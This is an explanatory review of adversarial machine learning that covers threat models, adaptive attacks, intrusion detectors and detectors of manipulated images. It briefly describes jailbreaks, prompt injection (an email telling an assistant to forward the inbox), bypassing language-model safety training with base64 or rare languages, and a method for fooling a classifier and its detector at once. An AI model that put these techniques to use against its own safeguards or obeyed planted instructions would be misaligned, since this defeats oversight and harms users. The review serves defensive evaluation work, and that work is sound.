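# Why defences tuned to known attacks fail, and why threats are hard to specify for learned detectors

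## What a defence has to assume about its attackers

In machine learning, developers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Many security tools are made this way, including spam filters, malware scanners, monitors that check a computer network for intruders, and the filters that keep chatbots from helping with dangerous requests. These tools are detectors, which means they label an input as malicious or harmless. People also attack machine-learning systems by searching for pictures that an image classifier gets wrong, or for wordings that make a chatbot misbehave, and developers build defences against these attacks. The field that studies these attacks and defences is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than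 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

Developers mostly build and tune their defences on known attacks, meaning attacks they have examples of or whose method they know. These defences often fail when an attacker does something else. The underlying problem is that someone training a detector has to specify what counts as a threat, and nobody can list every attack or fully define "malicious".

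### What a classifier's accuracy means

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. To make a spam filter, a developer collects many emails, has people mark each one as spam or not, and picks a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm then repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the model's answers are on the marked emails. After training, the developer tests the filter on marked emails that weren't used in training. If it gets 1% of those wrong, the developer can expect it to get about 1% of future emails wrong.

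That expectation holds if the training mail, the test mail and the future mail are "independent and identically distributed". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, pointed out that an attacker can violate both conditions. "Identically distributed" means that new inputs come from the same mixture as the old ones, but an attacker can send unusual ones, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. "Independent" means that one input has no bearing on the next, but an attacker can search for a single email that gets through and then send it a million times. The filter's error rate on that attacker's mail is then 100%, even though the 1% measured in the test was accurate. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, later complained that most research had dealt only with unusual inputs, and suggested models that change each time they run, so that an input that fooled the model once might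 not fool it again.

### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model get it wrong. In 2013, two research groups independently showed how to compute such alterations for neural networks. In photographs, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. An attacker might add pictures with a small white square in one corner to the training data, all with the same false label. The trained model then works normally on other pictures but gives that label to pictures with the square.

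A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to produce something it should refuse. Users have done this by asking the model to play a character without scruples, or by writing the request in a code the model can read.

A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker plants in data that a language model reads, so that the model serves the attacker and not its user. An email might contain a line telling the user's AI assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger. The trick works because the model receives its orders and its reading matter through the same channel. (Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection.)

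Defenders face different tasks with jailbreaks and prompt injections, even though the two attacks look alike as text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak, so a refusal is enough. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent and still wants the job done. If an attacker has planted an instruction in an email, for example, the model has to ignore that instruction and still use the rest of the email.

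### Threat models

A threat model describes the attacker a defence should withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define it by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treat it as part of the defence itself. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since some attacker can always win, for example by rewriting the model's parameters or swapping the picture for a different one. It helps to divide capabilities into what the attacker can reach and which changes the rules allow, because many of the disputes are about the allowed changes.

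An attacker's goal determines which errors matter. A malware author wants a scanner to classify a malicious file as harmless and has no interest in the opposite mistake. Someone trying to enter a secure building has a harder job, because the face-recognition system must misidentify them as a particular person with access. Researchers call an attack "targeted" if it needs one specific error and "untargeted" if any error will do.

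Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. There are many levels in between. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who see the model's probabilities from those who see only its final answer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who cannot query the model at all.

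An attacker's abilities depend on what they can access. Vassilev and colleagues list the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, the inputs it receives in use, and the documents a language model reads while working. Planting the white square requires access to the training data and, later, to the inputs. A prompt injection may require only a web page that the model reads. An attacker's abilities also depend on computing power, since many attacks are long automated searches.

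That leaves the permitted manipulations. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort them into five levels, from tight to loose:

- The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers will put up with it.
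- The attacker may submit anything that would not look or sound suspicious, such as a television advertisement that also gives an order to a voice assistant.
- The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Malware can look like anything if it still does its damage.
- The attacker may submit anything at all. The voice-assistant attack comes close to this if nobody is in the room to hear it.

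For a long time, research on images concentrated on small changes. In the usual setup, the attacker may replace an image x with any x' such that D(x, x') ≤ ε, where D measures distance and ε is the largest distance allowed. With one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. Gilmer and colleagues objected that this setup matched no security problem they could find, since pirates and malware authors have no need to be subtle. Goodfellow agreed that it was a toy problem but defended it as a tool for basic research, because a slightly changed picture of a cat is still a cat and needs no new label. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. That is a good reason to run the test, but passing it is no reason to trust a model because, as they also say, resisting small changes does not imply resisting anything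 else.

The meaning of a reported number also depends on the threat model. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing such rates across threat models. A backdoor that works in 90% of trials and a sticker that makes a robot fail 90% of its tasks have the same success rate but pose different risks.

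### The worst case and the average

Once the permitted manipulations are on paper, the error that a defender should worry about has a formula. Write A(x) for the set of everything into which the attacker may turn the input x. The worst-case error is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')\ \text{is wrong}\}\Big]$$

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the classifier gets x' wrong and 0 when it gets x' right. The maximum over A(x) is therefore 1 if the classifier misclassifies any permitted version of x. The expectation E averages this maximum over ordinary inputs, so the formula gives the share of inputs for which at least one permitted manipulation works. If the attacker isn't allowed to change anything, A(x) contains only x and the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

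Published evaluations often report something else, an average over a list of k attacks a₁, …, aₖ:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(a_i(x))\ \text{is wrong}\}\big]$$

Suppose a defence blocks 99% of attempts with each of nine attack types and 20% of attempts with a tenth. It blocks 91% on average, but an attacker who picks the tenth type succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker who can try all ten on each input succeeds at least 80% of the time, and up to 89% if the rare successes of the other nine all fall on different inputs where the tenth fails. A(x) may also contain an eleventh attack that always works. If the defender adds nine more attack types to the test, each of which the defence blocks 99% of the time, the average rises to about 95%, but the attacker's chances of success don't change.

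This is why Carlini and colleagues want testers to score each input by the attack that damages it most, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the same advice. This closes only part of the gap, because testers usually cannot compute the maximum over all of A(x). A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may move each of them by up to 8 steps in either direction on the usual scale of 0 to 255, there are up to 17 choices per number and about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures to check. Random sampling does not help much either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion tries, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Testers therefore run the best attacks they can devise. Successful attacks establish a minimum for the worst-case error, but a failed attack may only mean that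 the tester did not find a strong enough one. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for some models, but so far they cover specific inputs and narrow sets of changes.

If attacks come from tools that nobody adjusts, in proportions that stay the same, a defence's average performance is a fair forecast, so the worst case is not always the right measure. Defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow found that a hardened image classifier made enough extra mistakes on normal pictures, compared with an undefended one, that it was worth using only if attackers supplied more than about 7.1% of the inputs. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and a smarter attack would change the threshold, but it shows why a sensible operator might reject a defence that works.

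### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that the attacker fixes in advance and replays without regard to the defence, such as a stored list of jailbreak prompts. It is not very hard to beat. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure which ignores the defender's model produces just one more distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them, so that new inputs again resemble old ones. Goodfellow's example of a static attack that was beaten is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted lettering that websites once used to keep out bots. Its designers had to choose the distortions first, and other people then successfully trained neural networks to read them.

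When the defender moves first, an attacker can design or adjust an attack to beat that particular defence. This is called an adaptive attack, but researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, which He and colleagues call "defence-adaptive" and "iterative-adaptive". The first, usual in machine learning, describes an attacker who knows how the defence works. The second, from computer security, describes an attacker who tries something, looks at the result and tries again. An attacker can do either without the other, though a serious one will do both. For example, someone could read a paper about a filter and write a single prompt to slip past it, or know nothing about the filter and send five hundred variations until one gets through.

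The standard assumption about what an attacker knows comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it, as long as the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and say that testers should assume an attacker who knows the whole defence. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. New random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the real one. Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker with ample computing power, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day.

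Kerckhoffs's principle seems right as a standard for testing, because a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, and the reverse does not follow. Hiding a model from attackers also gives poor protection, since adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, and an attacker can practise on a copy. One can object that real attackers are often ignorant and lazy. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that attackers had evaded by cropping, masking and blurring images, with no optimisation. A defence that fails against an all-knowing attacker may therefore still stop a good deal of everyday crime.

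### Three ways to fail

When an attack gets through, the fault can lie in the promise, in the training or in the testing.

Some attacks fall outside the threat model. For example, a developer may claim that an image classifier withstands small changes to the pixels, and an attacker may rotate the picture instead. Carlini and colleagues say that this is "not a break" of the defence, because the developer never claimed that it would withstand rotation. They still consider the finding useful because it shows that the defence may have limited practical value. The remedy is a better specification, though it may not be possible to write one.

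Other attacks fall inside the threat model but outside the training, because the defence is meant to cover all of A(x) and the developer trained on only a few parts of it. Signature detection is an extreme case, since it flags only what matches a stored pattern of a known attack. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, can fail in a subtler way. The model can end up resisting only the attack it was trained on, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with that same attack will make it look stronger than it is. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models, which they call "mismatched generalization". A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in plain English may still answer the same request in a less common language or an encoding such as base64, which it can understand but its safety training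 did not cover. A more precise threat model would not have helped much here, since "refuse this request in any wording" was clear enough.

The remaining attacks are adaptive, meaning that somebody designed them to beat this particular defence. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of how each pixel should change to increase the model's loss. Some defences scramble the gradient, so the standard attacks fail. But the images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who understands the trick can find them using a similar, undefended model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed how common this kind of failure is. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got around every one, although almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks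 themselves. Often the developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence and had not adapted it to the new one. No single attack worked against all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that this sort of test cannot be automated. They judged the evidence for the defences worthless, but did not claim the same of the ideas behind them.

An incident can belong under more than one of these headings, as when a tailor-made attack is also of a kind that training never covered. Sorting incidents also requires a threat model precise enough for people to tell which attacks it permits. With a pixel budget, they can check this by arithmetic. With malware, someone has to check that the altered program still does its damage. With a detector that promises to catch "malicious" behaviour, there may be no agreed A(x). Its developer can then call any embarrassing attack out of scope while a critic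 calls the same attack a failure, and neither can cite a written definition to settle the dispute.

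## Network intrusion detectors and attacks they have not seen

Researchers have been writing programs to detect intruders in computer systems since about 1980. A network intrusion detector reads the traffic between machines, and some detectors also read the machines' logs. The detector raises an alarm when something looks like an attack, and a person then has to decide how to respond. Most of these programs use signature detection, anomaly detection or both. Signature detection requires someone to describe the attacks in advance, and anomaly detection requires someone to describe normal behaviour.

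### Describing attacks and describing normal behaviour

Analysts usually write the stored patterns for signature detection by hand. When new malware starts to spread, an analyst obtains a recording of its traffic, looks for something that ordinary traffic doesn't contain, such as an unusual string of bytes, and writes a rule. The rule specifies the protocol, the addresses and ports, the direction of travel, the bytes to look for, and whether to raise an alert or block the traffic. Snort and Suricata, two widely used free programs, compare passing traffic with large collections of such rules. The method is fast, and an analyst can see exactly why an alarm went off. *GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) reports that rule-based systems are still the main choice in many organisations, because machine-learning detectors are opaque and can raise a lot of false alarms. The weakness of signatures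 is that somebody has to see an attack before an analyst can write a rule for it.

Anomaly detection means learning what is normal and flagging whatever departs from it. Dorothy Denning set out the idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), where she hypothesised that someone who exploits a weakness in a system will use the system abnormally. A person guessing passwords causes many failed logins, and a person with a stolen account may log in at an odd hour or from an odd place. The detector records who did what to which file or program. From these records it builds a profile of each user, including measures such as how many logins fail in an hour or how much processor time a session takes. It compares new activity with the profile and reports large departures.

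One of Denning's tests for a large departure uses the average μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the values usually vary. The detector flags a new value x if

$$|x-\mu| > d\,\sigma$$

where the operator chooses d. A theorem called Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of normal values fall outside this range, whatever their distribution. With d = 4 that is 6.25%. If the values follow a bell curve, the true figure is only about 0.006%, so the number of false alarms depends heavily on the shape of normal behaviour.

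Denning's model has the advantage of needing no list of attacks, but the developer still has to decide what to measure, over what period, and how far from the average counts as an anomaly. The records it learns from should contain no attacks, or the detector will learn those as normal. An intruder can also gradually shift a profile of normal behaviour. Denning left open whether a detector could tell anomalies caused by intrusions from anomalies with other causes.

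### Why machine learning struggled with intrusions

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but few organisations relied on one. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) tried to explain why. Machine learning already worked well for filtering spam, recommending products and reading printed text, so they looked for how detecting intrusions differed from these tasks.

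Sommer and Paxson's main reason was that machine learning is better at finding similarity than novelty. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal traffic and treats everything else as anomalous. This works only in a closed world, where the examples cover all the normal traffic that can occur. They concluded that machine learning was better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding new ones, although the appeal of anomaly detection had been that it could find new attacks.

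Errors in intrusion detection also do more harm than errors in product recommendation. A customer ignores a bad book recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Spam filters are usable because their developers can tune them to let some spam through while almost never losing a real email.

Sommer and Paxson called the next reason the semantic gap. A detector can flag unusual traffic, but the operator wants to know whether it is an attack. The answer often depends on local rules. File-sharing traffic might be ordinary at a university and a breach of policy at a bank. No amount of traffic data contains those rules, so the developer has to get them from somewhere else.

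Network traffic varies far more than most people expect. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change a great deal within seconds or hours, even when there is no attack. Averaging over longer periods gives steadier numbers but can hide a small attack.

Finally, researchers had poor data for testing. Real traffic contains passwords and private messages, so organisations rarely share it. Many researchers were still using simulated traffic from 1998 and 1999, made for evaluations funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A detector tested on simulated traffic may be picking up quirks of the simulation.

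Sommer and Paxson recommended that researchers set a clear threat model and a narrow task, such as finding one particular kind of activity, rather than give up on machine learning. A developer can then say what the detector should find and why the chosen measurements would reveal it. The advice is sensible, but it sacrifices much of the appeal of anomaly detection, because a detector built for one kind of activity is not guaranteed to find others.

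### Rare attacks and false alarms

Axelsson had worked out the mathematics behind Sommer and Paxson's point about errors ten years earlier, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

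Intrusions are rarer still. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, which log a million events a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten events, make 20 events that belong to attacks. Write I for an event that belongs to an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\text{not }I)\,P(A\mid \text{not }I)}$$

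Here P(I) is 20 in a million, P(A | I) is the share of attack events that the detector catches, and P(A | not I) is its false positive rate. Suppose the detector catches all 20 attack events and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 20 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so 0.2% of its alarms are real. Other values of the false positive rate give these results:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms, if the detector catches everything | Real alarms, if it catches 70% |
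|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 67% | 58% |

How far an operator can trust an alarm depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate and only slightly on how many attacks it catches. Axelsson concluded that a site of the kind he analysed needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Drawing on studies of power station and paper mill operators, he argued that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

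The anomaly detectors whose results Axelsson could find had false positive rates at least ten times too high, and some were far worse. A few other detectors, including the best signature-based one in the DARPA evaluation, came close to the target. But the detectors in that evaluation caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them. Their false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks between training and testing but kept the same background traffic.

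The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. An intruder who stays for weeks leaves more than ten traces, and a detector can wait for several suspicious events before raising an alarm. The calculation is still a useful standard for newer results because it turns a percentage that looks small into an amount of work. It also shows why flagging everything odd can't make up for an incomplete list of attacks.

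### Hiding one kind of attack at a time

A simple way to test how a detector handles unseen attacks is to leave one kind of attack out of its training. Zaro (2026) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (a zero-day attack is one that defenders have had no chance to prepare for). Zaro had planned to make artificial "new" attacks by altering known ones, as other researchers had done, and included some truly unseen attacks only to check that the artificial ones behaved the same way. The two behaved differently, and that mismatch became the subject of the study.

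The data came from CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of five days of recorded traffic. Other researchers had found errors in its labels and in how it grouped packets, so Zaro used a corrected release and removed duplicates. This left about 1.7 million flows, each summarising one connection in 82 numbers, such as how many packets each side sent and the time between packets. The attacks fell into six families: denial of service (DoS), which overloads a server; distributed denial of service (DDoS), which does so from many machines; port scans, which look for open services; password guessing; botnets; and attacks on websites.

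Zaro trained four kinds of detector to separate attacks from harmless traffic. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a flow. The 1D-CNN and the FT-Transformer are small neural networks. Each detector gives a flow a score, and Zaro set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would exceed it. With every attack family in the training data, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks. Zaro then removed one family from the training data, retrained the detectors, and measured what share of that family's attacks they caught.

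The study also included two anomaly detectors, which trained only on harmless flows. An isolation forest gives a high score to flows that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct harmless flows, gives a high score to any flow it reconstructs badly. The table gives the percentage of each unseen attack family that the detectors caught, averaged over five runs.

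| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| DDoS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
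| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 4.6 |

The botnet and web results are weak evidence on their own because they come from only 221 and 32 flows per run. All four trained detectors caught unseen DDoS attacks, and Zaro thinks this is probably because the training data still included DoS attacks, which resemble them. But when DoS was the unseen family, the neural networks missed about 96% of the attacks despite having trained on DDoS, which the family names alone would not have suggested.

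The random forest's detection of unseen port scans also depended on chance. It caught more than 80% of them in two of the five runs and about a quarter in the other three. The runs differed only in their random choices, including which flows went into training. An operator who trained the detector once would not know which detection rate to expect.

The anomaly detectors did worst on average, despite scoring well on a common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless flow, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The isolation forest averaged 0.88 but caught only 10.5% of unseen attacks, and the autoencoder averaged 0.90 but caught only 4.6%.

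If every attack scores higher than 90% of harmless flows and lower than the remaining 10%, the AUROC is 0.90. But if the threshold lets only the top 1% of harmless flows raise an alarm, the detector catches no attacks, because a tenth of harmless flows score higher than all of them. Zaro explains the real results similarly, saying that harmless traffic has a long tail of odd flows and an attack has to be odder than nearly all of them to be caught. The autoencoder's AUROC on DDoS attacks was 0.96, but it caught only 0.6% of them, which illustrates Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap.

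The 1% limit was also lenient. If each event at Axelsson's imaginary site were a flow, the limit would allow 10,000 false alarms a day. A stricter limit could only have lowered the detection rates.

Zaro also ran the test meant to stand in for unseen attacks. The attacker could adjust 42 of the 82 numbers, mostly those that depend on what the attacker's machine sends and when, and could roughly double a typical one. Even under the strongest alterations, the detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attacks. The FT-Transformer did better than the 1D-CNN on altered attacks but slightly worse on unseen ones. Resistance to variations of a known attack was therefore a poor guide to performance on a new one, much as Sommer and Paxson had argued.

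The gap appeared again in a second traffic dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, although it was smaller for the tree-based detectors. On average, the random forest caught 83% of unseen attacks, XGBoost 71% and the 1D-CNN 29%. This traffic was still recorded on test networks, and larger neural networks might do better. Zaro also tried letting the tree-based detectors flag flows they were unsure about, which improved XGBoost's results but worsened the random forest's. That was a basic approach, and some methods for rejecting unfamiliar inputs have mathematical guarantees.

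### Rules that someone tuned before the attacks existed

A security team can do much better than a single detector by combining many weak signals. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how much this helps in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The company has 200 employees and produces about 415,000 log entries a day. The detectors read logs from 35 sources, a broader task than watching network traffic. Canale judged them by the share of attacks they find while raising at most ten false alarms a day, close to the rate Axelsson asked for.

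Simple signatures found 73% of the attacks, but with 4,640 false alarms a day. Two techniques helped. The first was tuning: during a 12-hour warm-up, the system learned which rules kept firing on harmless activity by which people and machines, and it silenced them there. The second was to keep a risk score r between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. A suspicious signal of weight w raises the score to

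$$1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

so two signals of weight 0.5 bring it from zero to 0.75. Rules that fire often get less weight. In one version, called graph fusion, part of each signal's weight also passes to connected people and machines, which helps when an attack crosses several systems. With tuned rules as its input, graph fusion found 71% of the attacks within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

This looks like a good answer to the base-rate problem, at least for attacks that someone had anticipated. Canale wrote 16 of the 26 attack types before tuning the rules and the other ten afterwards. Detection was much worse on the later ten, because combining signals better could not make up for signals that nobody had thought to collect. The tuned rules found 85% of the earlier attacks but 22% of the later ones, and graph fusion found 97% and 30%. A complete system, in which Google's Gemini 4 model reviewed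 some of the alerts at the end, found 88% and 17%.

Canale's comparison is less controlled than Zaro's because it uses two different sets of attacks, and the later ten may simply be harder to find. Zaro measured the same families with and without training on them. Canale's simulation is also easier than reality in some ways, since every system keeps complete logs. Canale therefore tried the detectors on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had posed as intruders. Potentially suspicious signals, such as a user's first login to a particular machine, went off 32,000 times a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the detectors found the testers' activity only once.

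One of Canale's failures was simple to fix. At first, none of the systems that stayed within the limit on false alarms detected an intruder who copied out huge amounts of data in a way that showed up in only one log. Canale then added a measurement of how much each user normally reads from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar one for data copied between sites. The system then detected 29 of these 39 attacks with no extra false alarms. The measurement had to account for the hour because a cruder version raised alarms about the nightly backups. The better specification helped, but Canale added it only after the detectors had missed these attacks.

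### A language model that writes signatures

The most optimistic recent result comes from signature-based detection. Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker trained a language model on more than 150,000 intrusion-detection rules and 50,000 rules for recognising malware in files. Their system, GenTI, writes new rules for Snort and Suricata. An analyst describes a suspected threat and supplies samples of its traffic, and the model drafts a rule. The system tests the rule on malicious and harmless traffic, reports any failures to the model, and repeats this until the rule passes. Final checks reject rules that the detector can't load, that don't fit the attack description, or that set off too many false alarms.

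Hadi and colleagues report that detection of unseen attacks rose from 45% to 87.4%, while the false positive rate fell from 8.5% to 2.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives 88.4% for unseen attacks, and it reports detection of known attacks as both 98.2% and 94.2%. The baseline was the same rule-writing system without the special training, not a team of human experts.

This claim depends largely on what "unseen" means. The test attacks came from a separate set of recordings from malware-traffic-analysis.net, a public site that collects malware traffic. Hadi and colleagues describe them as patterns that were "not explicitly present" in the training rules, but they do not describe separating the recordings from those rules by malware family or by date. A new recording of an old family could therefore count as unseen, even if the training rules covered close relatives. When they divided their rules into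 training and test sets, they kept the same mix of attack techniques in both. That is reasonable for testing whether the model writes good rules, but it is nearly the opposite of Zaro's method of removing a whole family.

GenTI also differs from Zaro's detectors in a more basic way, because it starts from an analyst's description and samples of the attack. Somebody has already noticed and recorded that attack, so for a defence it is a known attack, even if the model never trained on it. Zaro's detectors had to raise the first alarm without such help. GenTI may still be valuable, because a system that turns a fresh sample into a working rule within minutes would shorten the time an attack goes unrecognised. But it does not show that signatures can catch attacks nobody has seen. The 2.3% false positive rate is also a problem. If it applies to single events, it would mean about 23,000 false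 alarms a day at Axelsson's site.

Research in this area often defines the threat loosely. In *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) reviewed 289 publications on security defences that use generative adversarial networks. In these pairs of neural networks, one produces artificial data and the other tries to tell it from real data. Defenders use them to create extra examples of rare attacks or to model normal traffic. Of the 200 publications about detection, 179 named no specific threat condition. The review covers only this technique, so the share could be different among other detectors. Some vagueness is understandable in work on anomaly detection, which is meant to catch attacks of any kind. But an author who never says which attacks are new, and in what way, can call almost any test a test on unseen attacks. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues argue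 that a claim about zero-day attacks needs training and test data that differ by attack family or by date, because a random split puts closely related attacks in both sets. They also looked for evidence that the defences had kept working over time in real use, and found none in the 289 publications.

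## Detectors of manipulated images

Developers of intrusion detectors often can't say exactly what counts as an attack. For images, researchers can define an attack precisely by limiting how far each pixel may change. They struggled to build classifiers that stayed accurate within such a limit, and by 2017 several groups had turned to a task that looked easier: detecting and rejecting manipulated images without having to identify what they showed. These detectors also failed, even though the threat was precisely defined.

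### Where developers looked for a difference

The detectors' developers assumed that adversarial examples differ from natural pictures in some way a program can measure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested that assumption on ten detectors from seven papers.

Three of the detectors were classifiers trained on both natural and adversarial pictures. Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" label to the original classifier and retrained it. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to classify pictures as natural or adversarial. Metzen and colleagues attached such a network to the original classifier's inner layers, so that its input was the intermediate calculations instead of the pixels.

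Another three detectors used principal component analysis, which rewrites each picture as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The first patterns capture most of the variation among natural pictures, and the last capture almost none. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that the last patterns had unusual weight in adversarial examples. Bhagoji and colleagues gave the classifier only the first patterns, and Li and Li applied the analysis to the classifier's inner layers.

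Two detectors compared distributions. One used maximum mean discrepancy, a test that estimates whether a batch of suspicious pictures and a batch of natural ones came from the same source. The other used kernel density estimation, which works on single pictures and measures how close the classifier's internal description of a picture is to those of training pictures with the same label.

Feinman and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. They ran each picture through the classifier many times with different parts off and rejected it if the answers varied too much, hoping that natural pictures would keep their label and adversarial ones would not. The tenth detector blurred each picture before classifying it.

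### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

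A zero-knowledge attack is static, so a detector ought to stop it easily. Carlini and Wagner used a strong one, which searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported. Metzen's detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but against the stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural pictures. The batch test could not tell adversarial from natural pictures even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, density estimation scored 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than the pictures they came from.

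The detector relies on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. MNIST digits sit in the centre of a larger frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always black, and the last principal components consist mostly of these pixels. Standard attacks brighten them slightly, which the detector picks up, but an attacker can leave the border alone. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no difference in these components between manipulated and unmodified images.

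To attack with perfect knowledge, they merged the classifier and the detector into one function. For a classifier with N labels, they defined

$$G_i(x)=Z_i(x)\ \text{ for } i\le N,\qquad G_{N+1}(x)=(1+D(x))\cdot\max_{j\le N} Z_j(x)$$

Here Z_i(x) is the classifier's score for label i, and D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the picture. If D(x) is positive, the extra label N + 1 gets the highest score (as long as the classifier's top score is positive). If D(x) is negative, one of the ordinary labels does. G is therefore itself a classifier, so the attacker can run the usual search on it. If G labels a picture as a truck, the original classifier does too, and the detector does not flag it.

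An attack can fool the classifier and the detector together because both compute their scores from the same pixels. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the two scores can change the image to move both in the desired direction at once. *USAD* (2026), which presents a newer statistical detector, uses a simpler version of this attack for testing, in which the attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's score.

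Against Gong's detector, the search on G succeeded every time. The average change to an MNIST picture, measured by L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. Of the ten detectors, five did not make this attacker's task harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

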